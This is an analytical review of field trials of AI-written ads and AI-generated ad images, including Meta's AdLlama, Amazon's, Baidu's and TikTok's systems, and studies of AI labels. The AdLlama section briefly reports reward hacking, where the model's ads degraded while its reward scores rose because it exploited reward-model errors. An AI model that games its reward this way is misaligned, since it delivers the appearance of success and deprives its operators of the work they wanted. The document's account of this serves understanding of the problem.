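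The unusually broad baselines included ads that the two organisations produced in their normal way, ads by study participants trained for the task, ads by GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and ads from the search engine's own AI tool. *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* reports that the combined system outperformed the human writers and the standard models at both high and low budgets. GPT-2 was a far weaker general writer than GPT-4, so the added information and human review must have more than made up for the difference. The benefit seemed to shrink when AI had also improved the ad's landing page.

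The better ads sometimes cost more per click, which follows from how search engines sell space. In a simplified version of the auction, each ad gets a score equal to its bid multiplied by its quality, and the ads with the highest scores get the best positions. Each advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the next ad:

price per click = score of the next ad ÷ quality of one's own ad

Suppose the lamp shop bids $2 and its rivals have scores of 12 and 6. With a quality of 4, the shop scores 8, comes second and pays 6 ÷ 4 = $1.50. If better text raises its quality to 5, it still comes second but pays only $1.20. If its quality rises to 7, it scores 14, takes first place and pays 12 ÷ 7 = $1.71. A better ad therefore makes clicks cheaper until the ad overtakes a rival. Reisenbichler and colleagues included the cost predictor so that an advertiser could weigh the extra clicks against the price.

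Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) at Amazon tested a similar idea on a much larger scale in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*. They replaced general templates such as "Come Find Your Favorite <Keyword>" with ads written for each search term. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, wrote the ads from the titles and descriptions of matching products, without learning from clicks.

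The first test covered 3,000 search terms. Click-through rate rose by 1.21 percentage points on mobile phones and 0.38 points on desktop computers, but neither change was statistically significant. About 10% of the ads did not match the products on the site. For example, the system could interpret "Stanley Cup" as a reference to ice hockey when shoppers wanted a popular brand of drinking cup.

The researchers then took product information directly from the shop's own search results, which reduced the mismatches to about 1%. They also followed the search engine's advice to include the search term and a phrase such as "Buy Now", after finding that the successful ads in the first test tended to have both. The second test covered 10,000 search terms:

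| Measure | Mobile | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | +8% | +12% |
| Clicks | +8% | +9% |
| Click-through rate | +0.04 points (not significant) | +0.24 points (not significant) |
| Cost per click | −0.35% | −0.22% (not significant) |

The 9% is the rise in clicks, although the paper's abstract calls it a rise in click-through rate (CTR). People who saw the new ads were about as likely to click as before. Clicks rose because the search engine showed the ads more often, whereas in Fang and colleagues' trial Google showed the AI-written titles less often. On desktop, clicks rose by a smaller percentage than views, which would normally mean a lower CTR. The paper reports a small increase, which is possible if the researchers averaged the rates of individual search terms, so that rare terms counted as much as common ones.

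Liu and colleagues suggest that CTR stayed flat because the ads reached a wider audience, which may have included less interested people. The gain in the first test may also have been partly luck. The cost saving per click is small, so 8% or 9% more clicks raise total spending on the ads by nearly as much. The extra spending pays off only if enough of the new visitors buy something, and Liu and colleagues mention improved sales without giving a figure.

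### People writing with a model

In most marketing departments, a person writes with the model or edits its text. Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertisements, either starting from a model's draft or getting the model's feedback on their own, and judged the results by clicks on social media. Experts did worse when the model drafted for them, while non-experts improved when it gave them feedback. Ads that began as a model's draft were also more alike, as Kalman and Wan (2026) note in *Harnessing Abundance*.

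A likely reason is that writers stay close to whatever text is in front of them. An expert who starts from an average draft may improve it slightly instead of writing something more original from scratch. A beginner who writes first and then gets comments keeps their own idea and fixes its weaknesses.

For *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,310 Americans online in October 2024 and paired each with either another participant or an agent running on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report and could divide the work as it liked. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images. Participants did not learn until afterwards whether their partner was a person or an agent.

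The people working with AI each submitted 60–73% more ads, depending on the statistical method, so a person with an agent produced about as much as two people together. Other participants rated the text of the ads made with AI 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the images 0.13 points lower.

The researchers then ran 2,000 of the 11,138 ads on X, formerly Twitter, in January and February 2025. The ads appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks, a click-through rate (CTR) of about 0.15%. Neither CTR nor cost per click differed detectably between the two kinds of team. The confidence interval for the difference in CTR extends roughly 5% in either direction, so the trial rules out a large advantage for either kind of team but not a small one.

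The better text should have produced only a small advantage. Each extra point of rated text quality was associated with a CTR about 0.008 percentage points higher, so a difference of 0.32 points predicts an increase of 0.0026 percentage points. That is less than 2% of the average CTR and too small for even this trial to detect. Better images were associated with cheaper clicks, which would have favoured the human teams.

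The baseline was an ordinary pair of people with 40 minutes, not an advertising agency. X's software also decided which users saw each ad, so the results partly reflect how well it matched ads to users. Within those limits, the main benefit of the AI partner was saving one person's time.

### Separating response data from human selection

When a model tuned on response data and reviewed by a person beats a general-purpose model, the gain may come from the data or from the reviewer rejecting bad ads. An experiment could separate these effects with four groups, though none of these trials has all four: an untuned model, a tuned model, an untuned model with human selection, and a tuned model with human selection. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of response data, and comparing the first and third shows the effect of human selection. The fourth group shows whether the two effects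 add up.

Nextdoor's test comes closest to isolating the effect of response data, since ChatGPT and its instructions stayed the same and no person chose the subject lines. Adding a reward model trained on clicks changed the result from −2.8% to +1% compared with the old subject lines. Always sending the old lines would have scored zero, so much of that improvement came from reusing them. The click data accounts for the remaining 1%, or less if a simple rule about greetings would have produced part of that gain.

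These two explanations do not fully account for the search ad results. Reisenbichler and colleagues combined tuning, keywords and human review, so their system's lead over GPT-4 cannot be attributed to any one of them. In the larger Amazon test, human reviewers rejected only 2.8% of 150,000 texts, too few to explain an 8% increase in clicks. The product information and the search engine's style advice are more likely explanations. That advice may itself be based on the search engine's click data, and the researchers kept it partly because of the results of their own first test. Response data can therefore shape the ads without being used to train the model, just as years of campaign reports can inform a human editor's work on a draft.

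A trial at Wine Access, an online wine shop, was better placed to measure what human writers add to a language model's work. The shop sends subscribers two newsletters a day, each about a single bottle. The AEA RCT Registry's *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* describes the plan, which assigned 9,000 customers to each of three groups. One group would get emails by the human writers, one would get emails by a model, and one would get emails by the human team using and adjusting the model, so comparing the last two shows the writers' contribution. The trial ran for two weeks from 24 February 2025 and measured purchases and profits instead of clicks.

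This trial was one of three that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran with the shop. In another, a model trained on five years of the company's most successful emails performed about as well as the human writers and cost far less, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* AI-based approaches had the highest projected annual net profit in all three trials, and Chicago Booth quotes the researchers as saying the shop could reduce its writing teams.

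Whether an email was "successful" is only a rough measure of how well its wording worked, since an email about a famous wine at a good price will sell bottles however it is written. The registered design does not include a group that uses the same model without the company's data, so it can measure the contribution of the writers but not that of the five years of emails.

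## Meta's ad writer trained on clicks

Meta's trial of AdLlama, a language model that rewrites ads for Facebook, corresponds to half of that four-group experiment. It compared an untuned model with a tuned one, and people in both groups chose which texts to use. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, call their training method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that it produces more high-scoring outputs, and in this case the scores came from data on past clicks.

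AdLlama worked inside Text Generation, a feature of the tool advertisers use to set up ads. The advertiser types a text, the feature suggests other versions, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. One ad can carry up to five texts, and Meta's delivery software shows the best-performing ones more often.

When Meta launched the feature in November 2023, it used a 7-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. The model learned to copy ad rewrites that a larger version of Llama 2 had produced by following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". Meta then improved the model by adding rewrites from human contractors to its training data. AdLlama was trained from this improved version and compared against it in the trial.

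### Turning past ads into pairs

Before Text Generation existed, advertisers could already give Meta several texts of their own for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so Jiang and colleagues attribute differences in CTR to the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and made about 7 million pairs from them. In each pair, the text with the higher CTR counts as preferred.

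Suppose the lamp shop once ran an ad with two texts. Text A began "Working late? This lamp dims to suit your eyes" and had a CTR of 3.2%. Text B began "Our new desk lamps are now in stock" and had a CTR of 2.8%. The reward model reads each text and gives it a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of modelling contests between two options, turns the scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

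P(A beats B) is the predicted probability that A has the higher CTR. Both texts have the same prompt, x. Their scores are r(x, A) and r(x, B), d is the difference between those scores, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.9, then d is 0.3 and the predicted probability that A wins is 57%. A did win, so the prediction was right but not confident. Training measures the error as −ln P, where ln is the natural logarithm and P is the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The error here is 0.55. If the scores had been swapped, P would have been 43% and the error 0.85. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average error over all the pairs.

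Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both would change nothing. This is why pairs suit the task. A model that predicts CTR directly has to learn how many clicks a lamp ad normally gets, which depends on the picture, the audience and the industry. It can make fairly good predictions by recognising that one ad is for a restaurant and another for a house, without learning which of two lamp texts is better. Jiang and colleagues also trained such a model and found it worse at ranking similar texts.

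They give no figures for that comparison, but *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar one for video ads on TikTok. A model that judged videos one at a time picked the better performer in 52.9% of pairs, while a model trained on pairs did so in 60.9%.

Meta's reward model was right in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, which is not much better than guessing. As at Nextdoor, some of its errors must come from pairs in which luck determined which text had the higher CTR. Two equally good texts with 2,000 views each and an expected CTR of 3% would average 60 clicks each, but chance alone would typically separate them by about 11.

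The pairs also did not come from strictly random experiments, because Meta's software was already steering views towards the more successful texts. The two texts in a pair may therefore have reached different people. TikTok avoided this problem by setting aside some of its traffic, showing 12 videos for each product at random, and using only videos with at least 1,000 views.

A weak reward model can still be useful. Across 7 million pairs, chance errors largely cancel out, while a phrasing that helps a little in many different ads shows up as a consistent effect in the data.

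### Training the writer against the reward model

The next stage used about 5.5 million texts by human advertisers as starting material. The writing model produced new versions, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization made high-scoring versions more likely, a small step at a time. The aim was to maximise the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

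- x is the prompt, drawn from the collection of ad texts, and y is the text that the writing model produces in response.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that text.
- π is the writing model during training, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to possible texts after reading x. π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy from before this stage.
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π_ref. It is zero when they are identical.
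- length(y) is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the text.
- β and α are positive numbers that set the strength of the two penalties.

Suppose β is 0.05 and α is 0.005. One version of the writing model produces texts with an average score of 1.5, a divergence of 6 and an average length of 80 tokens. Its total is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.8. Another version has an average score of 1.3, a divergence of 2 and an average length of 40 tokens. Its total is 1.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.0, so training favours it despite the lower score.

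Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. The divergence penalty keeps the model close to one that already writes sensible text. Even with both penalties, the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising, because the model was exploiting errors in the reward model. Researchers call this reward hacking. Meta chose a version of the model from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgements.

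### The trial on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama (17,217) or the imitation model (17,632). They created about 640,000 ad variations. The researchers counted views and clicks in Facebook's mobile feed for all new ads that sought an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase, including ads that used no AI text.

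Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with the other model, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good, was 0.0296. The published standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 13.2% for the relative gain, so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

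The 6.7% figure is adjusted for each advertiser's earlier CTR, industry, budget and other traits. The raw rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gap of 13%. The adjusted figure is safer to quote because advertisers with many views dominate the raw totals, and a few large ones with unusually successful ads could have ended up in the AdLlama group by chance.

AdLlama also raised the average number of text variations per advertiser from about 16.8 to 19.9, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. But some of the 6.7% rise in CTR may come from having more texts. An ad with more texts gives Meta's software more to choose from, and the best of four texts will usually beat the best of three even if the average text is no better.

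On the other hand, the effect on ads with AI text could be larger than 6.7%, because that figure also covers ads without it. Only about 26% of the advertisers had created an ad with the feature between its launch and the start of the trial.

Advertisers also decided which suggestions ran, so the trial tested AdLlama with people choosing among its texts and has no evidence about the texts they rejected. A company that published the model's output automatically might get a different result. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could consider how likely advertisers are to select a text.

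Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the trial does not show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do. Nor does it show that the ads sold more, because purchase data were too sparse to use. Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but showing this would require data on sales and costs.

### Learning once and learning continuously

AdLlama was trained on one batch of past ad results and not updated afterward. If one of its ads failed in March 2024, the model was no less likely to write a similar ad in April. A system that learns continuously would publish its ads, collect the responses, retrain on them and repeat.

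Continuous learning can follow changes in what people respond to and correct the reward model's mistakes about new kinds of text. All 7 million of Meta's pairs consisted of human writing. As AdLlama's style moved away from that writing, the reward model had to score texts unlike any it had learned from, which makes reward hacking more likely. Results from AdLlama's own ads would have provided the missing examples.

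A reward model can score a text almost immediately during training, but a live ad needs many views over a long enough period before its CTR is reliable. Bu and colleagues therefore rejected direct training on live responses. They published their system's own videos, collected a million pairs over one month, and trained on those. This is slower than true continuous learning, but the model does learn from the results of its own ads.

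In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba used the same approach for product titles, with human-written titles as the baseline. In their first attempt, they showed different shoppers either an AI title or the existing human title for each product, then trained a model on 50,000 pairs in which an AI title had won. The new model's titles beat the human ones in only 42.1% of cases.

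Most products had too few views, so many winning titles had just been lucky. Models trained on products with more than 500 views picked the better title in 57.6% of test pairs, compared with 52.3% for models trained on products with 100 views or fewer. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two identical tests in parallel. A title that won both tests counted fully in training, and a title that won only one counted half. Larger wins also counted for more. They also had the model imitate a range of proven titles, which made its suggestions more varied.

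With these changes, the AI titles had a CTR 1.11% higher than the human titles, and advertising revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. The CTR gain is far smaller than AdLlama's 6.7%, but of the two, only this one is a gain over human writing.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has come closer to continuous learning. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the longer description under a search ad's title. Part of its reward comes from a model that predicts clicks, which Baidu updates every day with new data from its search ads. These updates affect the model that writes the descriptions only when Baidu trains it again.

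In a live test with more than 60 million ad views, Baidu's advertising revenue rose by 0.74% (confidence interval 0.13% to 1.40%). Unlike the previous system, the new one also revised its drafts in response to detailed criticism, so we cannot tell from the test how much the daily updates contributed.

Wei and colleagues also found that a version of Alibaba's method, which learns from a fixed set of past data, produced less attractive descriptions than Baidu's system. They measured attractiveness by predicted CTR, which was 7.8% for the version of Alibaba's method and 12.4% for Baidu's system. The comparison favours Baidu, because the predictions came from a larger version of the model used to reward Baidu's writer during training.

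### Letting a live test make the final choice

Meta's researchers have since tried a different way of using live responses, which left the writing model unchanged. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), a small scoring model trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests ranked the writing model's first five drafts. The writing model then took the ranking as input, criticised the drafts and wrote five more. After many such runs and a human review, the best candidates went into a live test.

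The main test compared 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by the AI system. Meta sent them to 5.1 million recipients in three batches, and after each of the first two it gave the better-performing versions a larger share of the remaining emails. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version, and the top six were all by AI. In two smaller tests, the best AI version led by 46.7% for a push notification and 36.2% for another email.

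These leads are much larger than AdLlama's, but they come from comparing the best of many AI texts with the best of a few human ones. In the main test, no more than 20 of the 40 AI versions beat the average human version. The system's advantage came from producing some exceptional texts and having enough recipients to identify them. A shop with 5,000 subscribers could generate the 40 versions just as cheaply, but it would have too few recipients to tell which was best.

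The scoring model ranked the final candidates poorly. The version it ranked first came 43rd out of 50, and the actual winner was 19th in its ranking. Lee and colleagues argue that it was still useful for making a shortlist, because its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human one. That is weak evidence, since a random choice of 30 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The scoring model may have helped more earlier, when it guided the revisions, but the live tests included no AI texts written without it for comparison.

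An offline check gives some support for that earlier role. Texts that had gone through one round of guided revision scored higher than the first drafts on a separate scoring model trained on different experiments, by a margin equivalent to winning about 59% of comparisons. The advantage shrank after a second and third round, the same problem Meta had when it trained AdLlama for too long.

### Did purchases rise with clicks?

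Neither of Meta's papers shows whether the clicks led to conversions. Lee and colleagues report opens and clicks rather than conversions, which they say take longer to arrive and are too noisy for comparing individual versions.

The most direct evidence comes from TikTok's video system, which Bu and colleagues compared before and after training it on the results of its own ads. The click-through rate rose by 2.72%, and the share of clicks that led to a conversion rose by 2.63%. Together, these imply about 5.4% more conversions per view. The increase in both is encouraging because ads that attract clicks by misleading people should lower the conversion rate among those who click.

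However, the training also used a second reward model, based on human judgements, that penalised clickbait and faulty videos. The result therefore does not show that training on clicks alone, which is closer to what Meta did with AdLlama, would also raise conversions. Bu and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

Another Baidu system, described in *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), uses predicted conversions as a reward. The predictions come from a model trained to estimate how often a search ad would lead to both a click and a conversion. In live use, conversions per view were 9.19% higher than with Baidu's old writing model. A newer language model that had only imitated successful ads, without the new reward, was already 5.25% ahead of the old one, so the full system's lead over the imitation model was about 3.7%.

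Wang and colleagues also added the rewards one at a time to see what each did. The table shows the results after 150 training steps. Semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions per view | Variety | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
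| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system, with penalties aimed at specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Baidu rewarded its model for predicted conversions, a measure closer to sales than clicks. Predicted conversions more than tripled, but the ads became more repetitive and less accurate or relevant. When Baidu also rewarded variety and semantic quality, about three quarters of the predicted gain disappeared. Some of it might return with longer training, because a model with several goals improves more slowly on each. But many of the highest-scoring texts were probably ones Baidu would not have wanted to publish, so the model's writing still needed to be checked.

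## AI-made display and video ads against human-made ones

Meta and Baidu trained their models to write text, but AI can now also make the pictures in display ads, the banners and thumbnails that appear beside articles and in social media feeds. People often notice the picture in these ads before they read any words. In several studies that counted clicks on real ads, AI-made pictures did as well as human-made ones or better. But when the research firm Ipsos showed 20 video ads to American viewers in 2026, the human-made ads did better.

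### Two pictures in the same campaign

Taboola places ads on news sites such as MSN and NBC News. In July 2023 it gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2 and captions with GPT-3.5. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI pictures with those that advertisers had supplied.

Ads with AI pictures had a click-through rate of 0.76%, which was 17% higher than the 0.65% for ads without them. The January 2025 version of the paper bases these rates on 370 million views. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports that the latest version covers over 500 million views.

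These raw rates can mislead, however large the sample. Suppose one campaign has a CTR of 1% and another has a CTR of 0.5%, whether the pictures are AI-made or human-made. If AI pictures get a larger share of their views from the first campaign than human-made pictures do, they will have a higher overall CTR without being better in either campaign.

Exner and colleagues compared ads that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign, with the same product and landing page. They found 1,186 such sets, containing 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers. About a quarter of the ads had AI-made pictures. Advertisers tend to keep their best ads running longer, so the researchers used data from each set only until one of its ads stopped running.

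Within these sets, the lead disappeared. Under the strictest controls, the estimated effect of an AI picture on the log-odds of a click was −0.040 (standard error 0.049). At click rates this low, that means a CTR about 4% lower, with a confidence interval from 13% lower to 6% higher. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* reports the same conclusion from the latest version, that AI pictures did about as well as human ones.

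The strictest controls may be too strict, because they include visual features such as brightness and contrast, which are part of what changes when AI makes the picture. If AI pictures got more clicks because they had more contrast, these controls would remove that benefit. Without them, AI pictures are estimated to get 7% fewer clicks than human-made ones, with an interval from 19% fewer to 6% more, so there is no sign that the controls removed an advantage for AI.

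Among ads aimed at purchases, the share of clicks that led to a conversion was roughly 18% higher with AI pictures, but the interval runs from about −5% to +46%. AI pictures therefore probably did not attract many more idle clicks, but this result does not show that they increased sales.

### Pictures that look AI-made

Exner and colleagues then asked five people to rate each picture on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters judged about 25% of the human-made pictures to be likely or definitely AI-generated, and recognised only 41% of the AI-generated ones.

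| Who made the picture | CTR if it did not look AI-made | CTR if it looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| A person | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These are raw rates again, but the comparison within campaigns shows a similar pattern. The estimated effect of using an AI picture depends on how artificial it looks:

change in log-odds of a click = 0.287 − 0.518 × L

Each picture has an average rating from 0 ("definitely human-made") to 1 ("definitely AI-generated"). At a rating of 0, an AI picture would get about 33% more clicks per view than a human picture with the same rating. At 0.5 it would get 3% more, and at 1 it would get about 21% fewer. The average AI picture had a rating of 0.49, which helps to explain why there was no clear difference overall between AI and human pictures.

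Exner and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of content that seems machine-made. But nobody randomly assigned pictures to look artificial. A picture may look AI-made because it has garbled lettering or a strange hand, and such faults could put people off even if they never thought about AI. Human-made pictures that looked AI-made had the lowest CTR, which fits either explanation.

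The advice on how to avoid an artificial look is also uncertain. Large faces made pictures seem human-made, while strong colours made them seem AI-made. In the January 2025 version, more attractive pictures seemed human-made, but *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), a summary by a co-author, lists attractiveness as a sign of AI. Perceptions may change as the technology improves. MediaCat reports that in a smaller test of image models from 2024 and 2025, the pictures were more convincing, but people still recognised some as AI-made.

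### Making an ad and editing one

Taboola's advertisers chose which AI pictures to run, whereas researchers at New York University (NYU) and Emory University made the ads themselves and bought space for them on Google's display network. They used a beauty retailer's past ads as the human baseline. According to *Digital Advertising's "Bitter Lesson" Moment*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, the researchers used Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E to make two kinds of AI ad. The first kept the layout of a human ad and added a face, a natural scene or an artistic filter, and the second was a new picture generated from a written prompt.

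*The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) found that ads made entirely by AI had a click-through rate up to 19% higher than human-made ads, where "up to" suggests that some comparisons showed smaller gains. Human-made ads edited with AI were not significantly better than unedited ones. These results come from the abstract published by Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that one of the researchers advises.

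Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a software vendor's blog post, reports a total of 105,999 views across all ad versions. If the human ads and the wholly AI-made ones each received a fifth of these views, and the human ads had a CTR of about 4%, the confidence interval for the 19% would run from about 9% to 30%. If the human ads' CTR were 1%, there would be fewer clicks, so the interval would be wider and would just include zero.

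In a separate experiment with nearly 700 people, participants found the edited ads less realistic, which made them less willing to buy. A generator that has to keep the original layout may produce a face or background that doesn't fit the rest of the picture, but it can make the parts match when it creates the whole image. However, Ipsos' *Misfits and the Machine* (2026), which tested 10 ads with 1,500 people, found that adding AI to human creative work could make an ad more effective.

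Letting AI redesign the product's packaging as well raised the click-through rate by about another 15%. A shop could use that finding only if it also changed the real packaging, because otherwise the ad would show a bottle that people could not buy.

### What a label costs

The same researchers labelled some of the ads as AI-generated or AI-edited. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that labelled ads had a click-through rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled human ads. This figure combines the effect of the label with that of any difference between the pictures.

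If the labelled ads were wholly AI-made, the label itself may have reduced their CTR even more, by 42% (1 − 0.685 ÷ 1.19). Wholly AI-made ads without a label had 1.19 times the CTR of the human-made ads, while the labelled ads had 0.685 times. The pictures probably don't explain the drop, because people in the experiment also rated identical images lower when they knew that AI had made them.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found a smaller penalty when ads carried no AI label. Participants who recognized an ad as AI-made were 21.2% less likely to prefer it, but about half of them still chose it over the human-made one.

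Where the law requires a label, a firm has to choose between a labelled AI ad and an unlabelled human-made one, so the 31.5% is the relevant figure. The Decoder says the EU's AI Act requires clear markings on AI content. A New York law that took effect on 9 June 2026 covers "synthetic performers", meaning AI-made figures that do not depict a recognisable person. According to *Why AI Ad Images Win Until They Don't*, a newsletter, advertisers who fail to disclose them conspicuously face a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law applies to the large, realistic faces that helped Taboola's AI pictures seem human-made.

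Labels may hurt AI-made ads less as labels become common and people stop noticing them, as has happened with many other notices. They could also hurt more if human-made ads come to seem more trustworthy by comparison. A four-month campaign is too short to show which will happen.

### An Instagram campaign that learned from clicks

Researchers at NYU and Emory used general-purpose image generators. In *Leveraging Generative AI to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Daviet and Nishimura (2026) instead built a system that learned from an outdoor-activities company's own customers and produced landscape backgrounds for Instagram ads.

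The method is called active learning, because the system chooses which examples to learn from. It worked as follows:

1. The system described every possible landscape with 304 numbers. Of these, 48 recorded the layout, such as where the sky, trees and water were, and 256 recorded the style.
2. One neural network estimated the probability that the company's managers would accept an image as suitable for the brand. Another predicted its CTR.
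3. In each round, the system selected the batch of images whose results would tell it most about where the best images were. These were not always the images with the highest predicted CTR, since testing a familiar kind of picture again would teach it little.
4. The company ran the batch on Instagram, and the results updated the predictions. Each batch had its own starting level, so that images tested in a busy week would not seem better than they were.
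5. After nine rounds, the system drew the final images at random, giving each possible image a chance equal to the estimated probability that it was the best.

The system planned each round assuming that an image would receive 4,000 views, or about 40 clicks at a CTR of 1%. With so few clicks per image, the networks had to find patterns across many images, such as a layout that tended to do well in several styles. The brand requirement made the search harder because managers were often unlikely to accept the images with the highest predicted CTR.

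*AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal publisher INFORMS, reports that an AI system's images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. Images from another AI system, which was designed only to make them attractive, had a rate of 0.78%.

The attractive AI images did 20% better than the designer's, and images from the system that learned from clicks and managers' preferences did 26% better than the attractive AI images. This suggests that learning from this feedback added something beyond AI's ability to draw landscapes, but the two AI systems may have differed in other ways that could explain the gain. The human baseline was only one designer working for one company.

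Eighteen months later, the company tested the system again during an important booking season without retraining it. The AI images had a CTR of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. The AI images' lead had fallen from 51% to 4%, and the INFORMS release gives no confidence interval for the 4% lead. INFORMS presents the result as confirmation that the learned patterns lasted. The lead may have shrunk because the patterns had become outdated, or because the company had better human ads by then.

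### Training on opinions instead of clicks

In *Picture perfect*, Heitmann, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate online car ads for attention, interest, desire and willingness to buy, then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on the ads with the highest scores. The main tests used the Polestar 3, a car too new to be in the generator's original training data.

*Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) reports that 50 AI-made ads scored an average of 4.55 out of 7, compared with 3.79 for real online car ads. Of the AI ads, 47 scored above the human average. The best human-made ad scored above the average AI ad but slightly below the best AI ad. Attractiveness does not seem to explain the gap, since the best-looking human-made ads scored lower than the AI ads.

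The comparison favoured the AI in two ways. To avoid technical faults, Heitmann and colleagues removed the text from the ads, which may have harmed human ads whose picture and words worked together. They also trained the generator on the same kind of ratings they used to judge it, while a carmaker may have designed its ads for a different purpose, such as announcing a discount.

The AI ads fell short when a product needed a surprising ad to stand out. This weakness is predictable because the generator learned from ads that had already succeeded. It can combine the features those ads share, but an ad surprises people by leaving some of them out.

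### Video ads in front of a panel

Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (May 2026) is the main evidence in favour of human-made ads. Ipsos and Syracuse University tested 10 pairs of video ads with 3,000 Americans. The human-made ads came from large brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. According to Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), they dated from before 2021 to ensure that no AI tools had been involved.

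For each ad, Google's Gemini model reconstructed a creative brief, the document that gives an advertising team the audience, message and tone. Gemini then turned the brief into a new idea and a list of shots, from which OpenAI's Sora 2 generated the video. Nobody edited the videos, although some ads took several attempts before they were good enough to test.

Viewers saw the ads among other distractions and then answered questions. Ipsos combined the answers into two scores:

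short-term effect = brand attention × change in behaviour

long-term effect = brand attention × change in relationship

Brand attention measures whether people remember the ad and link it to the right brand. The other terms measure whether the ad makes people more likely to choose the brand and whether it strengthens their connection with it. Human-made ads scored 14% higher on short-term effect and 17% higher on long-term effect. Ipsos did not observe sales but relies on earlier comparisons with market data, in which ads with high short-term scores were followed by larger sales increases. The long-term score is also a prediction from a single viewing, since real long-term effects are much harder to measure.

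The accounts from Ipsos and Syracuse University do not fully agree. Syracuse puts the human ads 11 points above Ipsos's benchmark for short-term effect and the AI ads five points below it. If the benchmark is 100, the gap is about 17% instead of 14%. Ipsos says 25% of people who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse puts that share at 13%, the same as for human ads. In both accounts, most viewers did not seem to recognise the AI ads, so suspicion of AI probably explains little of the gap.

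With only 10 pairs, the test's result also depends heavily on individual ads. The most effective was a human-made Christmas ad for the pet shop Chewy, and its AI counterpart was about average. If the two differed by 50 points, this pair alone would account for five of the 16 points between the averages. Some viewers may also have seen the human ads on television years earlier and remembered the brand, which could have given those ads an advantage.

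The AI ads did best when they showed a problem and a product that solved it, as with Febreze air freshener. They were weaker at telling stories, and only 30% tried to tell one, compared with 49% in Ipsos's wider research. Both Cheerios ads did very well. They shared a brief with a clear human point, that a healthy heart lets people be there for those who need them.

### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

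| Study | AI ads | Human baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exner and colleagues | Still pictures that advertisers chose | The same advertisers' pictures | Clicks | No clear difference |
| NYU and Emory | Still pictures that researchers prompted | A beauty retailer's past ads | Clicks | AI up to 19% higher |
| Daviet and Nishimura | Landscapes selected using clicks | One professional designer | Clicks | AI 51% higher, later 4% |
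| Heitmann and colleagues | Car pictures, tuned on ratings | Online car ads without text | Panel ratings | AI 4.55, human 3.79 |
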